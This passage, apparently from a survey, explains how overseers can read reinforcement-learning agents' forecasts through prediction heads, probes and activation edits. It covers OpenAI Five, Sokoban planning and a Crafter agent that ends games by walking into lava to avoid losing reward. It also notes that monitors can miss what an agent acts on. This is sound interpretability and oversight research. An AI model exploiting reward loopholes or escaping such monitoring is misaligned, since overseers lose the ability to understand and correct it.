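Towers and colleagues build the forecast into the agent's Q-function, in a method called Temporal Reward Decomposition. For each action, the network predicts the discounted reward at each of the next 40 steps, and one more output covers all later rewards. The agent adds up these predictions and takes the action with the highest sum. At first, the researchers trained the network only on the error in the sum, and the separate predictions did not converge to the right values. Many different sets of predictions have the same sum, so the researchers gave each prediction its own target, the next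 state's prediction for one fewer step ahead.

They retrained existing agents for three Atari games in this way. With 25 predictions, the new agents scored slightly higher than the originals, for example 399 against 387 in Breakout. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of aliens, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. Its predictions were confident for the rewards at steps 6 and 15, but its prediction for the fourth reward was spread over steps 30 to 40. Like reward decomposition, this method forecasts only rewards, whereas TPD can forecast any event someone has chosen to predict.

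An agent can also forecast its own actions. According to Saulières, only one of the surveyed works, on a system that recommends courses to students, explains a choice by the future actions it makes possible. More recently, *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) trained policies to output a short sequence of actions. The agent performs the first action, which is trained to earn reward, while the others are trained to match what the agent does later. Without this second objective, the later outputs could turn into noise. The sequence is a short-term plan, but the reader still has to work out what the actions would lead to.

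There is some evidence that forecasts help people recognise an agent's goal. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) describes a survey in which people tried to identify which of four goals an agent was pursuing in the maze game Ms. Pac-Man. For example, one agent collected dots while avoiding ghosts, and another mainly tried to stay far from them. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, reports that temporal explanations were significantly more effective for this task than two baseline methods. The temporal explanations included videos of similar situations from the agent's past and summaries of its predicted rewards written by a language model. People chose from a short list that contained the right answer, and an overseer of a new agent wouldn't have such a list.

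### What the averages still hide

TPD still averages over possible runs, so an expected fuel use of 2 units at some step can mean that the agent is certain to use 2 units or that it has a 10% chance of using 20. In a thesis, Salomonsson extended TPD to predict the full distribution of outcomes at each step, which would distinguish these cases. The method performed about as well as standard ones at controlling a cart-pole and the tilt of antennas in a simulated mobile network.

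For an event that either happens or doesn't, the probability at each step already gives the full distribution for that step, but it doesn't show how the steps are connected. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of being on the flower bed at step 3 and a 50% chance at step 4. Those forecasts are the same in two different cases. The robot may be certain to be on the bed at exactly one of those steps, or it may have a 50% chance of being there for both and a 50% chance of avoiding the bed altogether. The owner would probably care about the difference.

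*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) describes a method that can tell these two cases apart. It learns the different ways an agent might divide its time among places over a whole run, and how likely each one is. In the first case every run includes some time on the bed, and in the second only half of them do. But the method adds up discounted time over the run, so unlike TPD, it doesn't give a separate prediction for each step.

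## Adding prediction heads to large networks, and what they cost

Most of the forecasts described so far came from tables or from networks designed around the forecasts. When an agent already runs on a large neural network, engineers can add prediction heads to it instead. Each head is a small output network that makes a forecast from the agent's activations, the numbers its large network computes as it processes a situation. Heads add little computation because the agent already computes those activations to choose an action. Engineers must decide whether errors in the forecast can change the shared network as well as the head.

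### Where the prediction error goes

Training calculates how much each weight in the network contributed to an error, working backwards from the output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An error in a forecast therefore changes both the prediction head and the shared network that also chooses the actions. A stop-gradient prevents this by ending the calculation where the head meets the shared network. The head still receives the shared network's activations, but training treats them as fixed inputs, so forecast errors change only the head's weights.

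Without a stop-gradient, the program trains the shared network on a weighted sum of two errors:

total error = task error + λ × prediction error

Suppose the task error would raise a shared weight by 0.3 and the prediction error, before it is scaled by λ, would lower it by 0.5. If λ is 1, the weight falls by 0.2. If λ is 0.01, it rises by 0.295. With a stop-gradient, it rises by 0.3, as it would in an agent with no prediction head.

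The ESP model uses the same device in the other direction, to keep the value error out of its prediction network.

### The heads of OpenAI Five

In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program trained by reinforcement learning, beat the world champions at Dota 2. In this game two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, usually over about 45 minutes. Each of the program's heroes ran on its own copy of the same network, which had about 159 million weights. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that they often found it hard to infer the agent's intentions from its play. For example, they wanted to know whether it planned to attack a tower or was only doing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds. They added heads that read the output of the network's memory layer and made three kinds of forecast:

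| Forecast | What the head learns from | Effect on the shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Will the team win? | The result, 1 or 0 | Very small |
| Where will this hero rank among its team in resources collected? | The final rank, 1 to 5 | None (stop-gradient) |
| Will this hero soon help to destroy a given enemy building? | Whether it does, discounted by the time until then | None (stop-gradient) |

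The researchers give only "historical reasons" for treating win probability differently, so this is not evidence that a small shared error works better than none.

The training program used 30-second pieces of games, and most pieces ended long before the winner was known. The program labelled every step in the last piece of a game with the result. It labelled every step in an earlier piece with the head's own forecast at the end of that piece. If the head gave a 70% chance of winning after 30 seconds, all the steps in those 30 seconds got the label 0.7. This is a form of temporal-difference learning, and information about the result has to travel backwards through about 90 pieces to reach the start of a 45-minute game. Berner and colleagues report that the heads still reached "a degree of calibration and accuracy".

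The researchers discounted the building forecasts with a two-minute horizon. Like other discounted predictions, these forecasts combine how likely an event is with how soon it is expected, so they are not probabilities.

### What the forecasts showed

The researchers examined the forecasts from the first game against the champions. About five minutes in, the human team killed three of the program's heroes in quick succession, and the program's forecast chance of winning fell. About 18 minutes in, the program's team killed three human heroes and advanced together up the middle of the map, and the forecast rose to 95%.

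The researchers also replayed the game to successive versions of Rerun, an agent OpenAI had trained separately. Even an early, weak version identified some of the situations that lead to a win, and later versions' forecasts converged on those of OpenAI Five. This agreement suggests that the win forecasts are accurate, but also that they mostly reflect the state of the game, which makes them weak evidence of what a particular agent is planning.

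The building forecasts are more specific to the agent, because each concerns what one hero will do. In several cases the forecasts for all five heroes were high, and all five joined the attack. In a few others, the forecasts left out one or two heroes, who were busy elsewhere on the map. At one tower, the forecasts for two attacking heroes rose and then dropped to zero when human opponents chased them away. Units that the program didn't control destroyed the tower half a minute later, so the zero forecasts for the two heroes were correct even though the tower fell. At another tower, most of the attackers left to chase opponents just before it fell, and their forecasts dropped too.

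Berner and colleagues describe the first of these attacks cautiously, writing that the two heroes "plan perhaps to kill it". An agent with no plan beyond doing immediate damage would also destroy many of the towers it attacked, and a prediction head could learn to forecast this from the same activations. The forecasts show that the network held information about its heroes' future actions, but they don't settle the researchers' original question about towers.

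OpenAI also used some of the forecasts to make decisions. A hand-written script used the resource ranks to decide which heroes should buy items for the whole team. The stop-gradient prevented errors in the head that predicted these ranks from changing the network, but a wrong rank could still have changed how the team played. An overseer who wants a head to monitor the agent without influencing it therefore has to check how the head's output is used as well as how the head was trained.

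To choose heroes before a game, the researchers calculated the forecast chance of winning for all 4,900,896 ways of forming two teams from the 17 available heroes. The forecasts rated a hero called Earthshaker lower than people typically do. The researchers traced this to the agent's trouble with the geometry of one of Earthshaker's skills. The forecasts revealed this weakness because they predicted wins for teams that this agent would control.

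### Reading the agent or changing it

A stop-gradient head can only use information that the shared network already holds. If the garden robot's network discards everything that distinguishes the flower bed from the lawn, because neither earns a reward, the head can't forecast visits to the flower bed, however long it trains. A shared loss would push the network to keep that information, and the forecast would improve. But it would also change the agent, so the overseer would not be auditing the agent that training on reward alone would have produced.

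Most work on shared losses aims to make agents learn better, and researchers call the added predictions auxiliary tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained an agent to move through three-dimensional mazes using only the image on the screen. The same network also learned to forecast the next reward and to control how parts of the image changed. The agent averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for the standard agent it was built on, and learned about ten times faster. Horde's demons could not have improved one another's learning in this way, because each had its own weights.

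Jaderberg and colleagues used the reward forecast only to shape the network, so they could train the prediction head on a sample in which half the examples contained a reward. Rewards were much rarer in the agent's actual experience. An overseer who read the head's output as a probability would therefore expect rewards far too often.

The robot in *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) folds clothes, and its prediction heads forecast both success and where parts of the garment will be 30 frames later. Training favoured examples of good actions, which would have made the forecasts too optimistic, so Larchenko reweighted the heads' examples to represent all the data. When the forecast chance of success dropped sharply, the system saved the situation as one where the robot had just spoiled a promising fold. The system won the simulation round of a competition with 62 teams. Larchenko describes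 the work as a case study with few controlled comparisons, so the result doesn't show how much the heads contributed.

Results from recent controlled comparisons range from large gains to clear losses. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025), agents with a limited view learned to forecast their teammates' movements and rewards. In a football game, teams trained this way scored in 83.6% of attempts, compared with 8.4% for teams trained without the forecasts. In another game, where agents searched for a target, the extra training objective slowed learning at first, but the agents trained with it later overtook those trained with other methods.

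Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to output a short description of its current situation, including its position, goal, last action and inventory. This agent outperformed an otherwise identical one on all 15 medium-difficulty tasks in a grid world, but neither could solve the hardest tasks. Describing only the goal and the next subgoal did not help in the two tasks where the researchers tested it. An overseer can't rely on the line about the goal to show the agent's own objective, because its labels come from the simulator's definition of the task. The head therefore learns to output the goal the designers set, even if the agent pursues another.

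*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that learning to predict the network's own next internal state was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. The paper conjectures that additional predictions help when the reward carries little information and can interfere when it is informative enough.

*Wiring Matters* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm in a robot that learned by imitating demonstrations instead of from reward. A head forecast where the robot's gripper would next touch something. The robot completed 93.1% of tasks without the head, and 85.5% when the forecast error could change the shared network. It completed 96.2% when the researchers added a stop-gradient to block those changes and a connection from one of the head's internal layers to the part of the network that chooses actions. That layer contains more than the finished forecast,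 so someone reading the forecast would see only part of what the robot receives from the head.

Other designs reduce the conflict without cutting the shared network off completely. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) puts a small adapter network between the shared activations and the prediction, so that the prediction error constrains those activations less directly. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each of four prediction tasks its own network and combines the results. This worked better than training one network of the same total size on all four tasks, which the paper attributes partly to the tasks no longer pulling the same weights in different directions.

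An agent can score higher and still have changed what it pursues. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, rewarded agents for picking the odd one out from a set of objects. In one experiment, the correct object in training differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the reward did not favour any of these features. Some agents also learned to output explanations that mentioned only one feature, such as shape. In the test sets, a different object stood out for each feature. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, while those trained to explain one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

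All these agents had trained on the same rewards, so the prediction loss had changed which feature they pursued. The effect was large, though the experiment used only three training runs per condition. A designer could use this effect to steer an agent towards the intended feature. An overseer has reason to prefer a stop-gradient, because adding a shared head to find out an agent's objective could change that objective.

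### The cost in computation

The number of entries in a full belief map is the square of the number in the Q-table. The taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, which makes 3,000 Q-values and 9 million map entries. The table below also gives the number of weights in the neural versions, calculated from the layer sizes that Yau and colleagues list:

| Task | Q-table entries | Belief map entries | Weights in the Q-network | Weights in the map network |
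|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, in bins | 324 | 104,976 | About 68,000 | About 4.0 million |
| Taxi | 3,000 | 9,000,000 | About 1.0 million | About 3.9 million |

The taxi map's nine million numbers take up about 36 megabytes at four bytes each, which fits easily in a laptop's memory. But a task with ten times as many states needs a map a hundred times as large. With a million state-action pairs, the map would have a trillion entries and take up about 4 terabytes. Each training step also takes more work, because a Q-learning update in taxi changes one number, while the matching update to the map can change up to 3,000.

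Using a neural network instead of a table doesn't save space on a small task. The cart-pole map network has about 38 times as many weights as the table has entries. The taxi network has fewer weights than its table, but as listed it has only 500 outputs, one per state, so it no longer records which action the agent expects to take in each state.

Adding heads to an existing network usually adds far less overhead. Byrnes guessed that splitting a value function into about 20 parts would take a few per cent more computation. The robot head and its connection in *Wiring Matters* added less than 1% to the number of weights. Berner and colleagues estimated that the heads of OpenAI Five, together with logging and other borderline items, amounted to around 5% of the computation they counted for training. Huang and colleagues found that the auxiliary tasks lengthened an epoch, one round of training,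 from 68.67 to 73.98 seconds. This increase of about 8% was in a fairly small network, where the heads probably account for a larger share of the computation.

The number of weights that forecasts add to a network depends less on how many forecasts there are than on whether each action needs its own. A forecast that is a simple weighted sum of the 4,096 activations in OpenAI Five's memory layer needs 4,097 weights, so a thousand such forecasts would add 2.6% to the network. But they would describe only the future the agent expects from the present situation, as OpenAI's heads did. To see how the future would change if the agent acted differently, an overseer needs a forecast for each action, and OpenAI Five typically chose among at least 8,000. A separate output for each action would take about 33 million weights for a single feature, a fifth as many as the whole network has. The head could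 instead receive the action as an input, as the taxi map network does, but it would then have to run once for every action the overseer wants to compare.

Forecasting when each outcome will happen multiplies the number of outputs by the number of time steps. With 20 outcomes and 30 time steps, the taxi would need 600 forecasts for each state and action, or 1.8 million numbers in a table. That is only a fifth of the size of the full belief map, which would grow to 270 million entries if it had a separate layer for each time step.

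Adding 600 outputs to a shared network takes little computation, but using 600 separate networks would take much more, because each would have to learn how the environment works. Girstl and colleagues make this objection to training separate networks to predict reward and cost. Their design avoids the duplication by calculating both from one set of successor features.

### The cost in labour and coverage

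Someone has to choose what each head will predict and find a way to label it. Labeling is easy when a simulator records the relevant events. An and colleagues replayed demonstrations in a physics simulator that reports every contact between the gripper and an object, so nobody had to label images by hand. Nasir and colleagues wrote templates that the simulator filled in. Huang and colleagues needed a central program that could observe all the agents, but only during training. Outside a simulator, a robot may have no record of whether it crushed a flower. Lampinen and colleagues expect that people would have to write some of the labels for their explanations.

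A shared loss also requires setting a weight λ for each forecast. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that balancing auxiliary tasks against the main task requires tuning. A stop-gradient makes this easier because it prevents the forecast's loss from changing the shared parameters. An and colleagues used one and found that their robot's performance was insensitive to λ.

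Yau and colleagues suggest making belief maps practical for larger problems by predicting a few named concepts instead of individual states. A program would learn to recognise each concept from labelled examples. Their example is a pinned piece in chess, which can't move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. If the program could recognise pins, the map could explain a move by showing that the agent expects to pin a knight later. With 20 concepts, the map for taxi would shrink from 9 million entries to 60,000.

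This saving reduces coverage, because a map of concepts, like successor features, leaves out whatever nobody listed before training. The forecasts also depend on how well the program recognises each concept. If it learned "flower bed" from pictures of roses, it may not recognise a bed of tulips. The robot could then correctly forecast that the program will detect no flower beds on its route, and drive through the tulips.

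## Testing whether a prediction reflects what the agent acts on

A forecast may cover the right events but have little to do with how the agent chooses actions. People who call a forecast "faithful" can mean that it is consistent, that it is accurate, or that the agent uses it. A forecast is consistent if it agrees with the agent's value function, and accurate if it agrees with what happens when the agent acts. The agent uses the forecast if changing the forecast would change the agent's actions.

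### Each property without the others

The garden robot's forecast can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose the owner fenced off the flower bed last night. The robot's belief map still predicts 0.81 parcel visits by the shortcut, which is exactly consistent with its Q-value of 8.1. But both numbers are now wrong, and the program never uses the map to pick an action.

Now suppose there is no fence, but the robot's Q-values come from a neural network that overestimates, giving 12 for the shortcut and 11 for the corridor. A separately trained prediction head correctly forecasts 0.81 parcel visits by the shortcut. With a reward of 10 for the parcel, that implies a value of 8.1, which contradicts the Q-value of 12. Deleting the head would not change the robot's route, so the forecast is accurate but does not reflect what the robot acts on.

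Finally, suppose the flower penalty is high, so the robot normally takes the corridor. A safety rule makes it avoid any route where a separate head predicts more than a 50% chance of an obstacle. Sunlight on the corridor floor causes the head to predict a 90% chance, so the robot crosses the flowers, even though the corridor is clear and its Q-value is unchanged. The forecast is wrong and disagrees with the Q-values, but it caused the crossing, so an overseer who discarded it as inaccurate would lose the explanation for the robot's choice.

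*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly notes that an agent navigating a grid can make a move that is a mistake on the true grid but sensible on its inaccurate internal map.

Each property needs its own test:

| Property | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Multiply the forecasts by the rewards and compare the total with the Q-value | Wrong forecasts of unrewarded events |
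| Accuracy | Run or simulate the agent and compare the forecasts with what happens | Forecasts that are good on average but come too late |
| Use | Change the forecast, or the activations behind it, and see whether the agent acts differently | A source of the forecast that the change did not reach |

### Agreement with the values

Belief maps stored in tables are provably consistent, but an overseer has to check other forecasts. A forecast's agreement with the value of a state is weak evidence about the agent's next action. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent on a number line. The agent can step left or right and loses 1 for each step until it reaches its goal. If the goal is one step away, the value is −1 whether the goal is to the left or to the right. The distance to the goal is enough to calculate every value exactly,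 but not to determine which way to go.

A similar gap appeared in simulated tasks with cubes. One controller received a goal description that a network had learned for predicting values, and another received one learned for choosing actions. Both got correct intermediate goals, but the first succeeded much less often, even though its value estimates rose reliably along the best route. An overseer should therefore compare forecasts with the Q-value of each action, since Q-values at least rank the actions.

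Actor-critic agents choose actions with a policy network rather than by comparing Q-values. A value network, called the critic, helps train the policy network. A forecast can match the critic perfectly while the policy does something else.

### When the useless forecast has the lower error

The result of an accuracy test depends on how the overseer measures error, even though accuracy seems the easiest property to test. Suppose a robot spends steps 41 to 50 of a 100-step trip on the flower bed. Before each step, a head forecasts whether the robot will be on the bed at that step. A head that repeats the latest reading is wrong twice, when the robot enters the bed and when it leaves, so its squared errors add up to 2. Another head forecasts a probability of 0.85 before every step on the bed and 0.15 before every other step. It is off by 0.15 each time, so its squared errors over the 100 steps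 add up to 2.25.

The first head has the lower error. But just before the robot enters the bed, which is the last chance to stop it, the first head forecasts 0 and the second forecasts 0.85.

Kearney and Pilarski found this problem in data from a person operating a robotic arm. They compared two forecasts of the elbow's angle. One merely followed the angle, yet it had the lower error from moment to moment and over the whole trial. They also point out that any error score depends on which situations it covers, and that no set of situations is objectively the right one.

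Kearney and colleagues used their Minecraft experiment, with its late forecast of touching a wall, to test how a bad forecast affects others that depend on it. The agent moved around a pen measuring 30 by 30 blocks, with walls two blocks high. Each wall had a different colour at its base and a silver column in the middle. At every step the agent received 100 randomly chosen pixels of its view and a signal for whether it was touching something.

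One touch forecast came from a learner with many on/off features calculated from these inputs. The other, the late one, came from a learner whose only input was always 1, so it could store only a single number to use in all situations. That number rose while the agent was touching a wall and fell afterwards.

The researchers ran 30 trials and followed the learners for 250,000 steps. They measured error with RUPEE, a running average based on each learner's recent updates that estimates how far the learner is from the best forecast its own inputs allow. A learner with one constant input soon has almost nothing left to learn, so the useless forecast got the better score.

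The bad touch forecast caused errors in a second layer of forecasts, which predicted whether the agent could touch something if it turned left or right. Each learner in this layer had adequate inputs and used one of the two touch forecasts as its cumulant. When the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, the forecasts built on the bad touch forecast predicted a wall on its right before it had turned and a wall on its left while it was turning away. Yet their RUPEE scores were only slightly worse than those of the forecasts built on the good one. The researchers could see the difference because the pen was simple enough to work out the correct answers.

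As a remedy, they propose examining how each learner uses its inputs. Their method gives every input feature its own step size and adjusts it during training. The step size grows when successive updates push the feature's weight in the same direction, because one larger update would have been more efficient, and shrinks when the updates cancel out. A relevant feature should end up with a large weight and a small step size, so the researchers score each feature by dividing the size of its weight by its step size. For example, a weight of 0.8 with a step size of 0.01 scores 80, while a weight of 0.1 with a step size of 0.25 scores 0.4.

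Step sizes alone separated the good left and right forecasts from the bad ones. They stayed at about 0.25 for the forecasts built on the bad touch forecast and fell for the others. Step sizes did not separate the two touch forecasts, but the combined score did.

The experiment used one simple world and a deliberately weakened learner. The method also assumes a fixed list of features, while a deep network keeps changing its features as it trains. A high score is evidence that a forecast rests on relevant inputs, not that the agent acts on the forecast. In the experiment, the touch forecasts were inputs to other forecasts, not to a policy. An overseer who wants warnings can take the simpler precaution of separately scoring the forecasts made just before the event.

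### Why watching the agent can't establish use

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes two versions of a self-driving car that reads road signs giving the direction and distance to its destination. The first version uses only the direction, while the second can also recognise a junction from the distance and turn correctly. The two cars drive identically when both parts of the sign are visible. If someone covers the direction, the first car turns at random and the second still turns correctly.

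The distance on the sign helps an observer forecast how long the trip will take, even if the car ignores it. The observer can't tell from statistics about the car's ordinary driving that it ignores the distance. One of the paper's methods measures influence by hiding part of the sign and filling it in from the situations the car usually meets. This method gives distance and direction equal credit for a turn, even if the car follows only the direction, because either one is enough to identify the junction. Filling in the hidden part independently of the rest would give an unused distance no credit, but it can produce signs that don't exist on the route.

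To test whether an agent acts on a prediction, an overseer has to change something inside the agent and see whether its choice changes. In a design such as the ESP model, which calculates its choices from its predictions, the overseer can change a prediction directly. Most prediction heads don't feed into the agent's choice, so changing their output would have no effect on it. A head's input activations may still influence the choice, so the overseer has to find and change those instead.

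### Finding and changing the source

A common way to find the source is to fit a probe, a small model trained to predict a piece of information from the network's activations. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain that information, provided the probe didn't produce the answer by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by fitting noise. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control that Hewitt and Liang devised for probes of language models. They also train the probe to predict labels assigned at random to each word. If it does almost as well on those, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

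A good score on this control still doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions in the activations, and the network may use none of them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the final layer of image models that count objects, probes read the count accurately from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count.

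The usual next step is to edit the activations along the probe's direction and compare the effect with that of a random edit of the same size. Without this comparison, a change in behaviour is weak evidence that the agent uses that direction, because a large enough edit can disrupt any network. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output far more often than removing those that only the probe relied on.

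*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) applied the test to reinforcement learning agents. In each task, the agent chooses about half the symbols in a string, and the rest are random. The agent earns a reward only if the finished string meets a condition, such as ending in 1, 0, 1. To play well, it has to track a hidden state, such as how much of the required ending is already in place.

On the 1, 0, 1 task, probes could read the hidden state from the agents' activations, but the agents played far from optimally. To test whether the agents used this information, Allchin edited the activations to represent a different state and checked whether the agents switched to the action that suited that state. Across five training runs, they switched in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits. Two of the runs did no better than random, so only three showed clear signs that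 the agents used the information.

Allchin also tested seven agents trained with an added prediction loss. Their actions switched in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits. With so few agents, this result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a forecast is more likely to affect an agent's choices if it shapes the network during training.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

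The most detailed evidence that an agent uses forecasts nobody trained it to make comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned from reward alone, without a separate model of the game. The agent's network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 grid.

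The researchers fitted probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. A probe that reads the 32 numbers for one square and scores five answers has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The researchers also tried probes that read a block of nine squares, which have 1,440 weights.

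Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. They also trained the same kinds of probe on the raw picture of the board, to check whether the probes could be computing the agent's moves themselves. The probes that read the agent's activations did far better. Reading nine squares instead of one helped them very little, which suggests that the network stores the forecast for each square at that square.

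The decoded forecasts usually formed routes from boxes to targets. They often contained mistakes, mainly about how the agent would walk when it wasn't pushing a box, and the agent almost always corrected them on later moves. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the forecasts became more accurate as the network kept computing. The researchers therefore think that many of the mistakes are unfinished parts of a plan. An overseer who read the forecasts too early could conclude that the agent had settled on a route it was about to drop.

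To test use, the researchers designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They edited the activations so that squares on the short route represented "never" and the first square of the long route represented a move in that direction. The edit succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. In half of the 400 puzzles the routes were for the agent, and in the other half they were for a box:

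| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe edit | Agent's route: random edit | Box's route: probe edit | Box's route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe edits worked much better than the random ones in every layer, which is strong evidence that the agent uses these forecasts. The random edits still redirected the agent about 30% of the time, and their success varied widely between random directions, so a single successful probe edit would have been weak evidence without this comparison.

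*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines another network of the same design and finds that its plan can be read without probes. Many of the numbers the network stores for each square directly represent a future move in one direction. The paper calls each such set of numbers, one per square, a path channel. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced the share solved by 41.3%.

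The researchers also measured how often an edit made the agent take a different action that they had chosen. For forecasts of box movements, editing the channels worked 86.3% of the time, and editing along a probe's direction worked 82.5% of the time. For forecasts of the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The probe had missed part of the source of these forecasts, so testing only its direction would have underestimated how much the agent used them. Even 53.2% is probably too low, because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and they did not restrict the test to those moments.

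### Predicting the agent's next moves

An overseer who only needs to know what an agent will do next can use the agent's internal activity as evidence without establishing how the agent uses that activity. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained separate networks to predict the behaviour of four Sokoban agents. Two, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned model of the game. The third had the same design as the agent that Bush and colleagues studied, and the fourth was a standard agent that doesn't appear to plan.

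The first task was to predict the agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, a predictor that received only the current state and action was right 40% of the time. When it also received the line of play that MuZero had explored most, it was right 87% of the time. For the two agents without explicit plans, giving the predictor their activations improved accuracy only moderately. The activations may have helped only because they describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from, so the improvement doesn't prove that these agents have hidden plans.

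For the second task, the researchers painted a random empty square blue and asked whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Activations from the two agents without explicit plans didn't help predict the answer. The colour didn't affect reward, so these agents had probably not kept track of it. The explicit plans did help, because the researchers had trained the model of the game to reproduce the whole picture, including details that didn't affect reward. Agents without explicit plans may also fail to keep track of a flower bed that carries no penalty.

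Chung and colleagues also took the agents that had no explicit plans and simulated them in a learned model of the game. When the model was accurate, this gave better predictions than reading the plans of the other two agents. The researchers then made accurate models harder to learn by using a smaller network, cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves at random, or showing the agent in slightly wrong positions. Action predictions from simulation generally lost more accuracy than those from explicit plans. An agent in a faulty simulation meets situations it never met in training and may behave in ways it wouldn't in the real game. For predictions about the blue square, neither approach was consistently better.

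### Changing the inputs of a value function

Researchers can also test what an agent has learned by changing one detail of a situation and measuring how its predicted value changes. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) does this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, and gains or loses 0.1 for changes in its health. The paper examines the critic of an actor-critic agent after 10 billion steps of training.

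In Crafter, the agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. A critic that merely associated diamonds with reward would raise its estimate whenever a diamond appeared. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 situations from just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. In 95.61% of the situations, the critic gave the highest value to the version with both. The same test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, gave the expected result in 87.67% of situations. The critic gave a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, a higher value than an unripe one in 99.31% of situations.

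The method also uncovered a shortcut in the critic's predictions. The researchers swapped the agent's inventory, the items it carries, between an early and a late moment of the same game. In 89.1% of 10,000 games, the late inventory lowered the predicted value at both moments. This is reasonable up to a point, because each achievement is rewarded only once and a full inventory suggests that few are left. But the critic can rely on the inventory too heavily. For example, having a wooden pickaxe typically lowers the predicted value even when there is stone nearby, which the agent needs the pickaxe to collect.

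The agent also ended 69% of its games by walking into lava. This ends the game without any loss of reward, whereas an agent dying slowly of hunger or thirst loses reward with each point of health. In 71.84% of cases, the critic predicted negative future reward just before the agent entered the lava. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour disappeared, and the new agent did better at the two hardest achievements.

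These edits test the critic but not the policy that chooses the moves. To test whether the agent acts on the prediction, the researchers would have to make the same edits to the policy's inputs and record what it does. In the other 28% of lava deaths, the critic's prediction was zero or higher, so by the critic's estimate the agent would have done at least as well by staying alive. The prediction therefore doesn't explain those deaths, some of which may have been chance moves. The method also depends on someone thinking of the right edit, and no edit changes only what it is meant to change. For example, diamonds were replaced with stone, which the agent can also mine.

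### What built-in predictions and probes each offer

A prediction head behind a stop-gradient is much like a probe, since it reads the agent's activations without changing them. The main difference is that the head learns alongside the agent, so an overseer can see when during training a forecast changed. With a probe, the overseer can see this only if someone has saved earlier versions of the agent.

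The more important difference is what the forecasts learn from. Bush and colleagues labelled their probes' training data with what the agent went on to do. Such a probe learns to predict what happens, so it may correct a false expectation that the overseer needs to see. A probe fitted to games played by the blackjack agent that expected a hit on 15 always to lead to 20 would learn the true odds. The agent's belief map keeps the mistake because it learns from the same experience as the Q-values.

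A shared loss could also make a Sokoban agent keep track of the blue square. If an agent had discarded that information, no later probe could recover it. With an ESP agent, the overseer doesn't have to search for a connection between the predictions and the choices. However, both designs change the agent.

An overseer can fit a probe to an existing agent without changing it, even after an accident, to look for something nobody thought of during training. Probes can also find forecasts that the agent was not explicitly trained to make, as in Sokoban, and they show which activations an experimenter should edit.

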